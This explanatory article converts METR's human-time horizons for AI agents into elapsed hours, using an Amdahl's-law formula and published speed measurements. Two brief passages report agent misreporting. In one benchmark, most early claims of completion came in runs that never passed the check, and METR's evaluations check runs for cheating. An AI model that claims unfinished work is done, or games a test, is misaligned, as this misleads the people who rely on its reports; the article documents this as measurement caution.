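# Converting the human-time horizons of AI agents into hours and days of unsupervised work

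## What a time horizon measures and what it does not

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in hours of human work. An AI agent is a language model running inside software (the harness) that lets it issue commands, read the results and act again until it finishes the job or uses up its budget. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons has circulated widely since. People often misread the chart, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

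An agent with a 16-hour time horizon has, by METR's estimate, an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled human 16 hours. The most common mistake is to think the agent would run alone for 16 hours. It might finish that task in three hours, or need thirty if a long computation holds it up. METR writes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures, that a horizon reflects "the difficulty of a task, rather than the time an AI spends" on it. In a separate note on the limits of the measure, METR describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

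### How METR arrives at the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method, which starts from a suite of tasks, 170 in the original version. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security problems that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. One mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. Seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and count as eight hours each. A program scores every task.

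To measure how long tasks take people, METR hired contractors to attempt the HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the agents, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. Across all three groups of tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, while the ordinary average would be two and a half hours. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and because it predicts the agents' results better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

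RE-Bench gave each person a fixed eight hours to score as high as possible. An agent has to reach the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours.

Next, each agent attempts each task several times (six, in METR's current procedure), and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

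p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, because at *t* = *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 0.8 on the same curve. With natural logarithms, that length is h · e^(−1.39/β). In Kwa and colleagues' data, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

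The horizon is therefore a crossing point on a fitted curve, not the length of the longest task a model can complete. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 paper but succeeded at several tasks that take people more than four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes the figures, opens by describing a model's duration as the longest task it can complete, though it then sets out the correct method.

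The curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on METR's later suite of 228 tasks. Human time was still a decent proxy for difficulty, but difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 human minutes and climbed steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

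### Three clocks

Time horizons are measured in human time, the hours a skilled person needs for a task. Agent working time is the time the agent spends generating text and issuing commands. Elapsed time is the total time from the start of a run to its end, including all the time the agent spends waiting. Anyone who wants to know whether a run will finish by morning needs to estimate elapsed time.

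Suppose a task would take a human 16 hours. The agent spends four hours reading, writing and debugging, and six hours waiting for a training run that it cannot speed up. Its working time is four hours, and the elapsed time is ten. The elapsed time would be six hours if the training run took two hours, and more than three days if the run took three days, but the agent's working time would be four hours either way.

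METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish agent working times because the exact speed varies too much with which company serves the model and how the agent is set up. A horizon therefore gives only one of the three times, the time a person would take.

Human time is also counted in working hours. Kwa and colleagues take a one-month horizon to mean about 167 hours. By the same count, a one-week horizon is roughly 40 hours spread over five working days, whereas a calendar week has 168 hours. An agent that worked at human speed without pausing would finish a "week" of human time in less than two days.

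### What the human hours contain

The people whose completion times are used to measure task length are skilled. Most attended highly ranked universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. But they lack the context that someone already on a project has, such as where things are in the code, what broke last time and what the organisation cares about. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

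Kwa and colleagues measured how much familiarity with a codebase matters, using a small set of real issues from one of METR's own repositories. One issue took a maintainer of the repository 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed minor changes before the maintainers could accept it. Over the four issues with both timings, contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If those ratios held for long tasks, a 16-hour horizon would cover work that an insider does in one to three hours. The ratios probably shrink as tasks grow, since learning a codebase is partly a one-off effort, and four small issues are weak evidence for any particular ratio. Still, it is hard to doubt that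 timing people who don't know the codebase makes the horizon longer.

Other features of the timing shorten the measured durations instead. The contractors are likely better than the average software engineer. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which were often more than half of all attempts on the longer tasks, so the ratings for those tasks come only from people who finished. Kwa and colleagues think this may make those ratings too low.

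They also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see where the time went. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the attempts, they spent more than a quarter of their time refreshing their memory of things such as how to forward a network port. An agent does most of this very quickly, so a horizon includes some human time that an agent barely needs.

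Converting a time horizon to elapsed time also depends on whether the human hours include waiting for computers. In RE-Bench they almost certainly do. Its problems include fine-tuning a small language model into a chatbot and predicting the best design for a large training run from a series of smaller ones. Each person had eight hours from start to finish, so the time spent training models must have come out of those eight hours. HCAST is less clear. Kwa and colleagues rate a task by the duration of the successful attempts, and their account of the timing mentions no deduction for time when a test or script was running. The HCAST times therefore probably include such waits too, but how large a share they make up is unknown.

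Time horizons do not include time spent waiting for other people or for physical processes. The suite has no tasks in which the worker goes back and forth with another person, and a contractor or agent can solve every HCAST task by typing into a command line. Nobody in METR's sample waited for a manager's approval or for a cell culture to grow. A real project with the same number of human hours may well involve both kinds of waiting.

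### What counts as one task

A time horizon describes single tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could split them up and finish in an hour. Searching ten million words for a few particular sentences doesn't count as a long task either, because it can be split up in the same way. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

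A time horizon counts only hours of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so a long unsupervised run does not show a long horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon could work through the thousand problems for days, failing at some and moving on, without ever needing to complete more than an hour's worth of dependent steps.

METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as an environment that changes by itself or a mistake that cannot be undone. The average score was 3.2 and the maximum was no higher than 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. The kind of work matters even more. METR found horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times shorter than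 for software, and estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Current values and the 16-hour ceiling

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models on it. It corrected an error in its curve fitting that March, so later versions of the January figures differ somewhat. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally.

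| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | METR |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

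The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite has too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them; the other lengths are estimates. Once an agent passes most of the long tasks, its fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the edge of the data, and the crossing point depends on a handful of results. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. That limit comes from the suite and doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working.

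METR has since changed the test it uses to measure time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026, uses tasks that, according to Newsroom America, should take people far longer than the old ones and are in some cases more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is a press summary, so its figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. At that pace, a horizon published six months ago is already too low by a factor of about three.

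Figures from inside a company look much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. That puts the 50% point at around three hours, compared with roughly forty on METR's tasks. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's horizon measures performance on benchmarks and that forecasts built on it badly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can handle.

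He is right that a benchmark horizon should not be applied to office work without adjustment. But part of the gap may come from whose hours are being counted. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, three of those hours could be fifteen or more for METR's contractors, even at the low end of the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. The rest of the gap presumably comes from messier work. Anyone converting a horizon into elapsed time should therefore estimate how long the actual task would take a capable newcomer, and use a horizon measured on the same kind of work.

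## The formula for turning human hours into elapsed hours

Converting an estimate of how long a task would take a person into an estimate of the agent's elapsed time requires three more numbers: how fast the agent works, how much of the person's time is spent waiting, and how much extra waiting the agent will have.

If a task takes a person 16 hours with no waiting, an agent that works five times as fast needs 16/5 = 3.2 hours. The speed ratio, *s* (here 5), is human time divided by agent working time on the same work, excluding waits from both. The next section covers how to measure it.

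Suppose instead that the person spent four of the 16 hours waiting for a training run. The waiting share, *w*, is then 4/16 = 0.25. The agent does the other 12 hours of work in 2.4 hours, but the training run still takes four. The elapsed time is therefore 6.4 hours, twice the 3.2 hours the agent would need if all 16 hours had been work.

The agent may also meet waits that the person did not. Say it starts at 6 p.m., stops at 11 p.m. to ask which of two datasets to use, and gets a reply at 7 a.m. Those eight hours are an added wait, *R*. They bring the elapsed time to 14.4 hours, and the agent finishes at about 8:24 in the morning. With *H* for human time and *T* for elapsed time, the whole calculation is:

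T = H · [(1 − w)/s + w] + R

Elapsed hours equal the human working hours divided by the agent's speed, plus the human waiting hours at full length, plus any new waits.

*R* can become the largest term. To measure one model's horizon, METR launches about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory should finish in about a day. But the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because METR also has to set up the model, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and have people check for cheating.

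### Amdahl's law

Without *R*, the formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it is sped up. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against people who expected large gains from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not help with it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The overhead alone would therefore limit the speedup to between five and seven times. Dividing 1 by half of 40% gives 5, and dividing 1 by a third of 40% gives 7.5.

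His paper contained no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula that people now use. In the terms used here, it gives the overall speedup, which is human time divided by elapsed time:

H/T = 1 / [(1 − w)/s + w]

Waiting corresponds to Amdahl's sequential computing, and the agent's speed ratio to the number of processors. As *s* grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/w, which is 4 in the example. The agent needs at least four hours at any speed, because the training run takes that long.

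The maximum speedup is much lower when the agent speeds up only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to chip design. If writing the design takes up 20% of a project and an AI tool does it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times faster. The 20% is an illustration, not a measured share. Wang also works through a case where keeping records of past checks, which plays the same role as *R*, adds 4 units of time to a 100-unit project and reduces the speedup from 1.23 to 1.18.

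For the 16-hour task, the elapsed times at different speeds are:

| Speed ratio | No waits | Training run (w = 0.25) | Training run and overnight reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 h | 16 h | 24 h |
| 2 | 8 h | 10 h | 18 h |
| 5 | 3.2 h | 6.4 h | 14.4 h |
| 10 | 1.6 h | 5.2 h | 13.2 h |
| 20 | 0.8 h | 4.6 h | 12.6 h |
| 50 | 0.3 h | 4.2 h | 12.2 h |
| No limit | 0 h | 4 h | 12 h |

Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before. Going from *s* = 5 to 10 saves 1.2 hours, and going from 10 to 20 saves 0.6. Halving the training run to two hours would save two hours at any speed, and an agent at *s* = 5 would have to become six times faster to save as much by speed alone. With the overnight reply included, the agent at *s* = 5 takes only slightly less time than the 16 hours the person worked.

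Waits too short for a person to care about also start to matter. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told an Nvidia conference that developers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but such delays will hold back agents that work much faster than people. If these waits make up 2% of the 16 hours, or about 19 minutes, they take up 9% of the elapsed time for an agent at *s* = 5 and half of it at *s* = 50.

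So *w* has to come from the person's hours, not the agent's log. In the main example, the training run takes 25% of the person's time but 62.5% of the agent's (four hours out of 6.4). Using 62.5% in the formula would give 11.2 hours instead of 6.4.

### How much work fits into a given time

Often the elapsed time is the known quantity, and the question is how much work the agent can do in it. Solving the formula for *H* gives:

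H = (T − R) / [(1 − w)/s + w]

An agent at *s* = 5 with no waits can do 120 human hours of work in a 24-hour run. If a quarter of the human time is waiting, that falls to 60 hours. If the agent also has to wait eight hours for a reply, it falls to 40 hours, a normal working week. If *R* is at least as long as *T*, the agent spends the whole run waiting and does no work.

This assumes the agent waits for a reply only once. If it needs a reply for every 16 human hours of work, on average, and each reply takes eight hours, every human hour of work adds half an hour of waiting. The 24-hour run then covers only 24/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 27 human hours of work.

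Gustafson's objection to the way people used Amdahl's law rests on the same distinction. At Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, three physics simulations ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. Their sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which the formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people use a larger machine to run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, while the sequential parts, such as loading the program, take no longer than before. Likewise, a single approval at the start of an agent's project matters less as the project grows. But if every change to a model requires a training run, the time spent on training grows with the project, and Amdahl's limit on the speedup stays the same.

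So greater speed has two effects on a long run: the agent finishes a task at its horizon sooner, and a run of fixed length has room for more work. At *s* = 5 with no waits, an agent with a 16-hour horizon finishes a 16-hour task in 3.2 hours, assuming it succeeds, and then needs another task. To spend 24 hours on one connected task with an even chance of success, it would need a horizon of 120 hours, or 240 hours if its speed doubled. An agent that gets faster without becoming more capable can therefore fill less of the day with a single task.

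An agent can fill a full day with a shorter horizon if it spends part of the day waiting. With the training share and the single overnight reply, 40 human hours fill the 24-hour run, so a 40-hour horizon is enough. Separate small jobs can also fill the time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, interprets Gustafson's argument as a reason to use agents to solve more routine problems in the same time, rather than to solve a fixed problem faster.

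### Working weeks and calendar weeks

Horizons count working hours, so a week is 40 hours and a month is 167 (fifty 40-hour weeks divided by 12). AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* uses the same convention. The US government computes hourly pay from a 2,087-hour year, according to OPM's *Computing Hourly Rates of Pay Using the 2,087-Hour Divisor*, which would make a month 174 hours. The difference is about 4%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any horizon.

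| Human working time | Calendar time for a person | Agent at s = 5, no waits | Agent at s = 5, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 day | 1.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 40 hours | 1 week | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 167 hours | 1 month | 33 hours | 67 hours |

An agent can run for all 168 hours of a calendar week, 4.2 times the 40 hours a person works. Over a full week, this factor multiplies the agent's speed, so at *s* = 5 and with no waits, the agent does 840 human hours of work, or 21 working weeks. With a waiting share of 0.25, it does 420 hours. The factor of 4.2 comes entirely from nights and weekends, so it doesn't apply to a run that starts at 9 a.m. and ends before lunch. It doesn't belong in the formula because *T* already counts every hour on the clock.

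Some waits are also easy to miss because they fall outside human working hours. A researcher who starts a 12-hour training run at 6 p.m. has the results the next morning. The run takes none of her working hours, so it appears in neither *H* nor *w*. An agent that needs the results to continue has to wait the full 12 hours, and those hours belong in *R*. An agent with a question after office hours may also have to wait until morning for a colleague's answer, even if a person could settle the same question in ten minutes during the afternoon.

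### Waits that overlap with other work

The formula adds up work and waits as if they came one after another. In real projects some of them overlap, and elapsed time then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed a method for finding it in the late 1950s, to schedule large projects. A planner lists the steps, notes which ones depend on others, and adds up the durations along each chain. The longest total is the least time the project can take, provided there are enough people or machines to work on the other chains at the same time. One agent can do only one piece of its own work at a time, so its working steps have to follow one another even when they don't depend on each other.

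In the 16-hour example, suppose the agent can spend one of its 2.4 working hours writing documentation during the training run. The project then takes 5.4 hours instead of 6.4. Or suppose the agent asks its question just as the training run starts, and has nothing else to do while it waits for both. The reply comes four hours after the run ends, so the two waits together take eight hours instead of 12, and the project takes 10.4 hours instead of 14.4. In that case, *R* should include only the four hours between the end of the run and the reply.

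The person may also have worked during waits. Suppose they write documentation for all four hours of the training run. They are never idle, so *w* is zero, and the formula gives 3.2 hours for the agent. But the agent finishes the documentation in 48 minutes and then has to wait another 3.2 hours for the training run. The elapsed time is 6.4 hours, the same as if the person had done nothing during those four hours. A record of a person's idle time can therefore miss waits that a faster worker would have. Listing the jobs themselves, with their durations and what depends on them, is safer.

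Wang makes the same point about chip design. A tool that writes designs faster may save no time if the designs were already waiting for a compulsory review or a slot on a shared machine. He therefore recommends recording when each step starts and ends and what it depends on, rather than adding up the running times of separate tools.

### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula describes one agent. A second agent would not double *s*, because some steps cannot start until others finish. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models on tasks that the researchers had divided up in advance. Teams gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps mostly depended on earlier ones. Even on highly parallel tasks, their speedups were significantly below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

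The formula also needs a single speed ratio for the whole task, which is total human hours divided by total agent hours. If the agent does six of the 12 human working hours at ten times human speed and the other six at twice human speed, it needs 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 hours, so the ratio is about 3.3. Averaging the two speeds would give a ratio of 6 and an incorrect estimate of two hours. The slow stretches affect the ratio most because they take up most of the agent's time.

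The waits may also change with the agent's speed. Wang points out that a queue builds up when tools produce designs faster than the checking machines can handle them. Suppose a person submits one test an hour, each taking 30 minutes on a single machine. The machine is busy half the time. An agent that submits five an hour without waiting for the results creates 2.5 hours of testing every hour, and the backlog grows until it stops. An agent that waits for each result before submitting the next test avoids the backlog, but the testing limits its pace. If the agent has faster hardware than the person, *wH* overstates the wait, and the agent's own waiting time should replace it.

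Finally, the formula needs an estimate of *w*, and errors in that estimate matter more as agents get faster. If the waiting share of the 16-hour task is somewhere between 0.15 and 0.35, the elapsed time, leaving out added waits, is between 5.1 and 7.7 hours at *s* = 5 and between 2.7 and 5.8 hours at *s* = 50. At *s* = 50, the high estimate is more than twice the low one.

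## Measuring how many times faster an agent works

METR's "several times faster" gives only a rough value for *s* in the formula. METR attributes the speed mainly to agents taking fewer actions, because they have less to look up and can often write a piece of code in one go where a person would use trial and error. Many agents also write code much faster than a person does. METR links to the raw data behind its horizons but doesn't report exact agent times, so anyone who wants a ratio for a particular agent has to measure it.

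### Timing the agent and splitting its log

The measurement starts with tasks that people have already completed while being timed, as similar as possible to the work in question. The agent gets the same instructions, files and tools, and an external clock records how long it takes.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, built a timing system of this kind for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The clock starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when the agent ends the task or reaches a limit. The timed period excludes preparing the virtual machine and scoring the result. The system records how long the computer takes to carry out each action and return a screenshot, and counts the rest of the timed period as agent time. Pauses the agent requests, for example to let a menu open, are listed separately. In one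 set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 99.0 seconds per task on average: 93.9 seconds of agent time, 4.7 seconds of requested pauses and 0.3 seconds of other computer time.

For longer jobs, the log should separate the time the model spends generating text, the time commands spend running, and the time the agent sits idle, such as while it waits for a reply. Some command time should count as waiting, such as the time a test suite takes to run, which is the same whoever starts it. Opening a file is so quick that it can stay in the working time. The person's hours must be sorted in the same way.

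Suppose a person needs five hours for a task, including an hour of test runs, and the agent's log looks like this:

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, thinking, writing, short commands | 240 min | 48 min |
| Test runs | 60 min | 60 min |
| Waiting for an approval | none | 12 min |
| Total | 300 min | 120 min |

The speed ratio is 240/48 = 5, and the overall speedup is 300/120 = 2.5. Removing the test runs from the agent's log but not from the person's hours would give a speed ratio of 300/48 = 6.25.

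Human and agent times also need to be averaged the same way. METR's task lengths are geometric means, so dividing them by the arithmetic mean of an agent's times makes the agent look slower than it is.

### The timings that exist

Two of the best-known tests of long tasks give no usable ratio of human time to agent time. RE-Bench, for example, fixes the time in advance, so it measures how much people and agents achieve in that time, but not how long each needs for the same result.

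The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a 32-step simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours and reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI gave each model five attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It gives no running times to compare with the human expert's 20 hours.

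The estimate of human time is also uncertain. AISI earlier estimated that a 32-step corporate network attack, apparently the same one, would take a human 14 hours. Using that figure would lower any speed ratio by 30%. The best run at that time completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about six of the 14 hours (about 43%), so counting steps would have overstated how much of the work the agent had done.

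The best recent pair of timings comes from reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled form. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models two challenges that human analysts had already solved. The three strongest models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) understood the programs about as well as the best humans. They took 628 seconds on one challenge, compared with 4,498 for people, and 666 seconds on the other, compared with 2,797, which makes them 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast. Neither the models nor the analysts could run the programs, so they spent little time waiting, and these ratios should be close to the true difference in working speed. The human group was selected partly for speed, so the agents' lead over a typical analyst is probably larger.

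The logs also fit METR's explanation. People kept rereading parts of the program, while the strong agents jumped around, collected a lot of code and rarely returned to any of it.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They hired 48 freelancers for 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about 1/28 as many. Each agent action must therefore have taken about three times as long as a human one on average, so the agents were faster because they took fewer actions. The action counts somewhat overstate this difference, because an agent can enter an entire file in one action while a person types a phrase. The agents date from 2025, and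 their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Agents are much slower when they have to use a mouse. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of a user interface, the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. The slowest averaged 71.8 seconds per successful task, which implies a person needed about three seconds. On the longer desktop tasks of OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues measured an average of 89.5 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, compared with a human reference of 111.94 seconds. The human figure comes from a different set of tasks, so this only suggests rough parity.

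| Work | Human time | Agent time | Human time ÷ agent time | Model or agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, one challenge | 75 min | 10.5 min | 7.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 | Doria and colleagues |
| Reverse engineering, the other challenge | 47 min | 11 min | 4.2 | The same three | Doria and colleagues |
| 16 office and engineering tasks | 100% | 11.7% | 8.5 | ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands (two models) | Wang and colleagues |
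| Desktop tasks | 112 s | 90 s | about 1.25, on different tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Parts of a user interface, slowest setup | about 3 s | 72 s | 0.05 | GPT-5 mini | *ComponentBench* |

Some published ratios are far higher, but they probably compare different things. *AIRTBench* (2025) reports a security challenge that took people 41.6 hours on average and various models 0.4 to 1.4 minutes, a ratio of at least 1,700. Another of its challenges took people an average of 2,440 hours. That is more than 100 days around the clock, so the human times almost certainly include nights, weekends and weeks when nobody was working on the problem.

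For work in text and code, the usable measurements lie between about 4 and 9, which agrees with METR's "several times". A ratio of 5 is a reasonable starting value. For work done with a mouse and screenshots, a ratio of 1 is safer, and even that is too high for very small tasks.

### What makes a measured ratio wrong

METR's statement covers only tasks that agents complete, and failed runs tend to be longer. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analysing microscope images, found that runs with very low scores took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least half marks. All six agents showed this pattern. Within any one task, however, longer runs scored no better or worse than shorter ones, so the pattern probably arises because hard tasks take longer and fail more often.

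Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, found a similar gap on a set of mathematical programming problems, where the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median success. They therefore divide all the tokens spent on a problem by the number of correct answers. They point out that otherwise an agent that guessed a plan and gave up whenever the plan was wrong could look extremely efficient.

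The measured speed also depends on when the timer stops, which should be when the agent first produces a result that passes the task's check. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), agents had three hours for each task, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol first claimed to have finished after a median of 7 and 8 minutes. Across all the models, 92% of such claims came in runs that never passed the check. Stopping the timer at the first claim would produce very high speed ratios for work that nobody could use.

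METR counts only successful human attempts, which makes the ratio too low. Human times for long tasks can also come from very few people. For example, AISI has only a few timings for its six longest security tasks.

The choice of person can matter even more, because METR's contractors were much slower than maintainers who knew the code. *H* and *s* therefore have to refer to the same kind of person. Suppose a task takes a maintainer two hours and a contractor ten. An agent five times as fast as the contractor needs two hours, the same as the maintainer. But someone who divides the maintainer's two hours by five will expect the result in 24 minutes.

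A ratio based on the agent's log also leaves out the time people spend on its output. Some freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study used their own AI tools. Those who handed over entire tasks were 17.7% slower than those who worked without AI, largely because they had to check and debug the results. Those who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster. The people who handed over entire tasks may also have been less skilled, so AI may not explain the whole slowdown. Better agents will not necessarily reduce this work in proportion. METR warns in its note on the limits of time horizons that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

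To see how much these omissions matter, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person four hours, with no waiting. It succeeds at six, taking 40 minutes on each, and fails at four, taking 80 minutes on each. A person spends 20 minutes checking each result, then an hour fixing minor faults in each of two of the successful ones.

| What the count includes | Human hours replaced | Hours spent | Ratio |
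|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 24 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Failed runs as well | 24 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Checking as well | 24 | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Repairs as well | 24 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| All ten tasks, with a person redoing the four failures | 40 | 30.7 | 1.3 |

The agent is six times as fast as a person when it succeeds, but the whole process, including checking and repairs, is only 1.3 times as fast across the ten tasks. The value *s* = 6 is the right one for predicting how long a successful run will take. The hours spent on checking and repairs should be added separately, not included in *s*, because a faster model does not make the person who checks its work any faster.

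### Settings that change the ratio

The same model can be much faster or slower depending on its reasoning effort, a setting in many models that controls how much text they write for themselves before acting. More reasoning usually takes longer. Aggarwal and colleagues found that raising the effort from low to medium increased the average time of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld from 127 to 250 seconds without improving its score. But with an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the same change cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds and raised the score from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, the older model kept repeating actions that didn't work.

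The harness can matter as much. GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort averaged 161 seconds when the researchers connected it directly and 325 seconds inside OpenAI's Codex, where its scores were slightly lower. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took 127 seconds when it could send several actions at once and 183 seconds when it had to send them one at a time.

Speeding up the computer an agent uses can make the agent take longer overall. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time the computer spent on each task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but GPT-6 Astra's total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots now sometimes arrived before the application had reacted, so the agent had to look again.

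Over five repetitions of the same setup, GPT-6 Astra's average of 89.5 seconds varied by only about two seconds. Twofold differences therefore come from the setup rather than chance, at least for averages over 50 tasks. The provider's serving speed, covered in the next section, can change from month to month. A speed ratio is only useful when reported with the model, reasoning setting, harness, provider and date.

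### Whether the ratio changes as tasks get longer

Converting a horizon of 16 or 40 hours requires a speed ratio for tasks of that length, but the longest reliable human time in the table is 75 minutes. It is unknown whether an agent's speed advantage grows or shrinks as tasks get longer than that.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that it shrinks: computers search faster than people but less selectively, so their search time should grow faster as proofs get longer. Holmes and Schmitt tested this idea with tokens in place of machine time. They fitted the relationship

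tokens per correct answer = a · (human time)^b

where *b* above 1 would mean that the agent loses ground on longer problems. For 20 of the 25 model setups, *b* was below 1. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long cost only 4.4 times as many tokens. The five exceptions were all models inside more elaborate solving loops, which are closer to the agents that people leave running for hours. The fit also includes only problems that a model solved at least half the time. Lowering that threshold to a quarter raised GPT-5.4's *b* to 0.75, still below 1.

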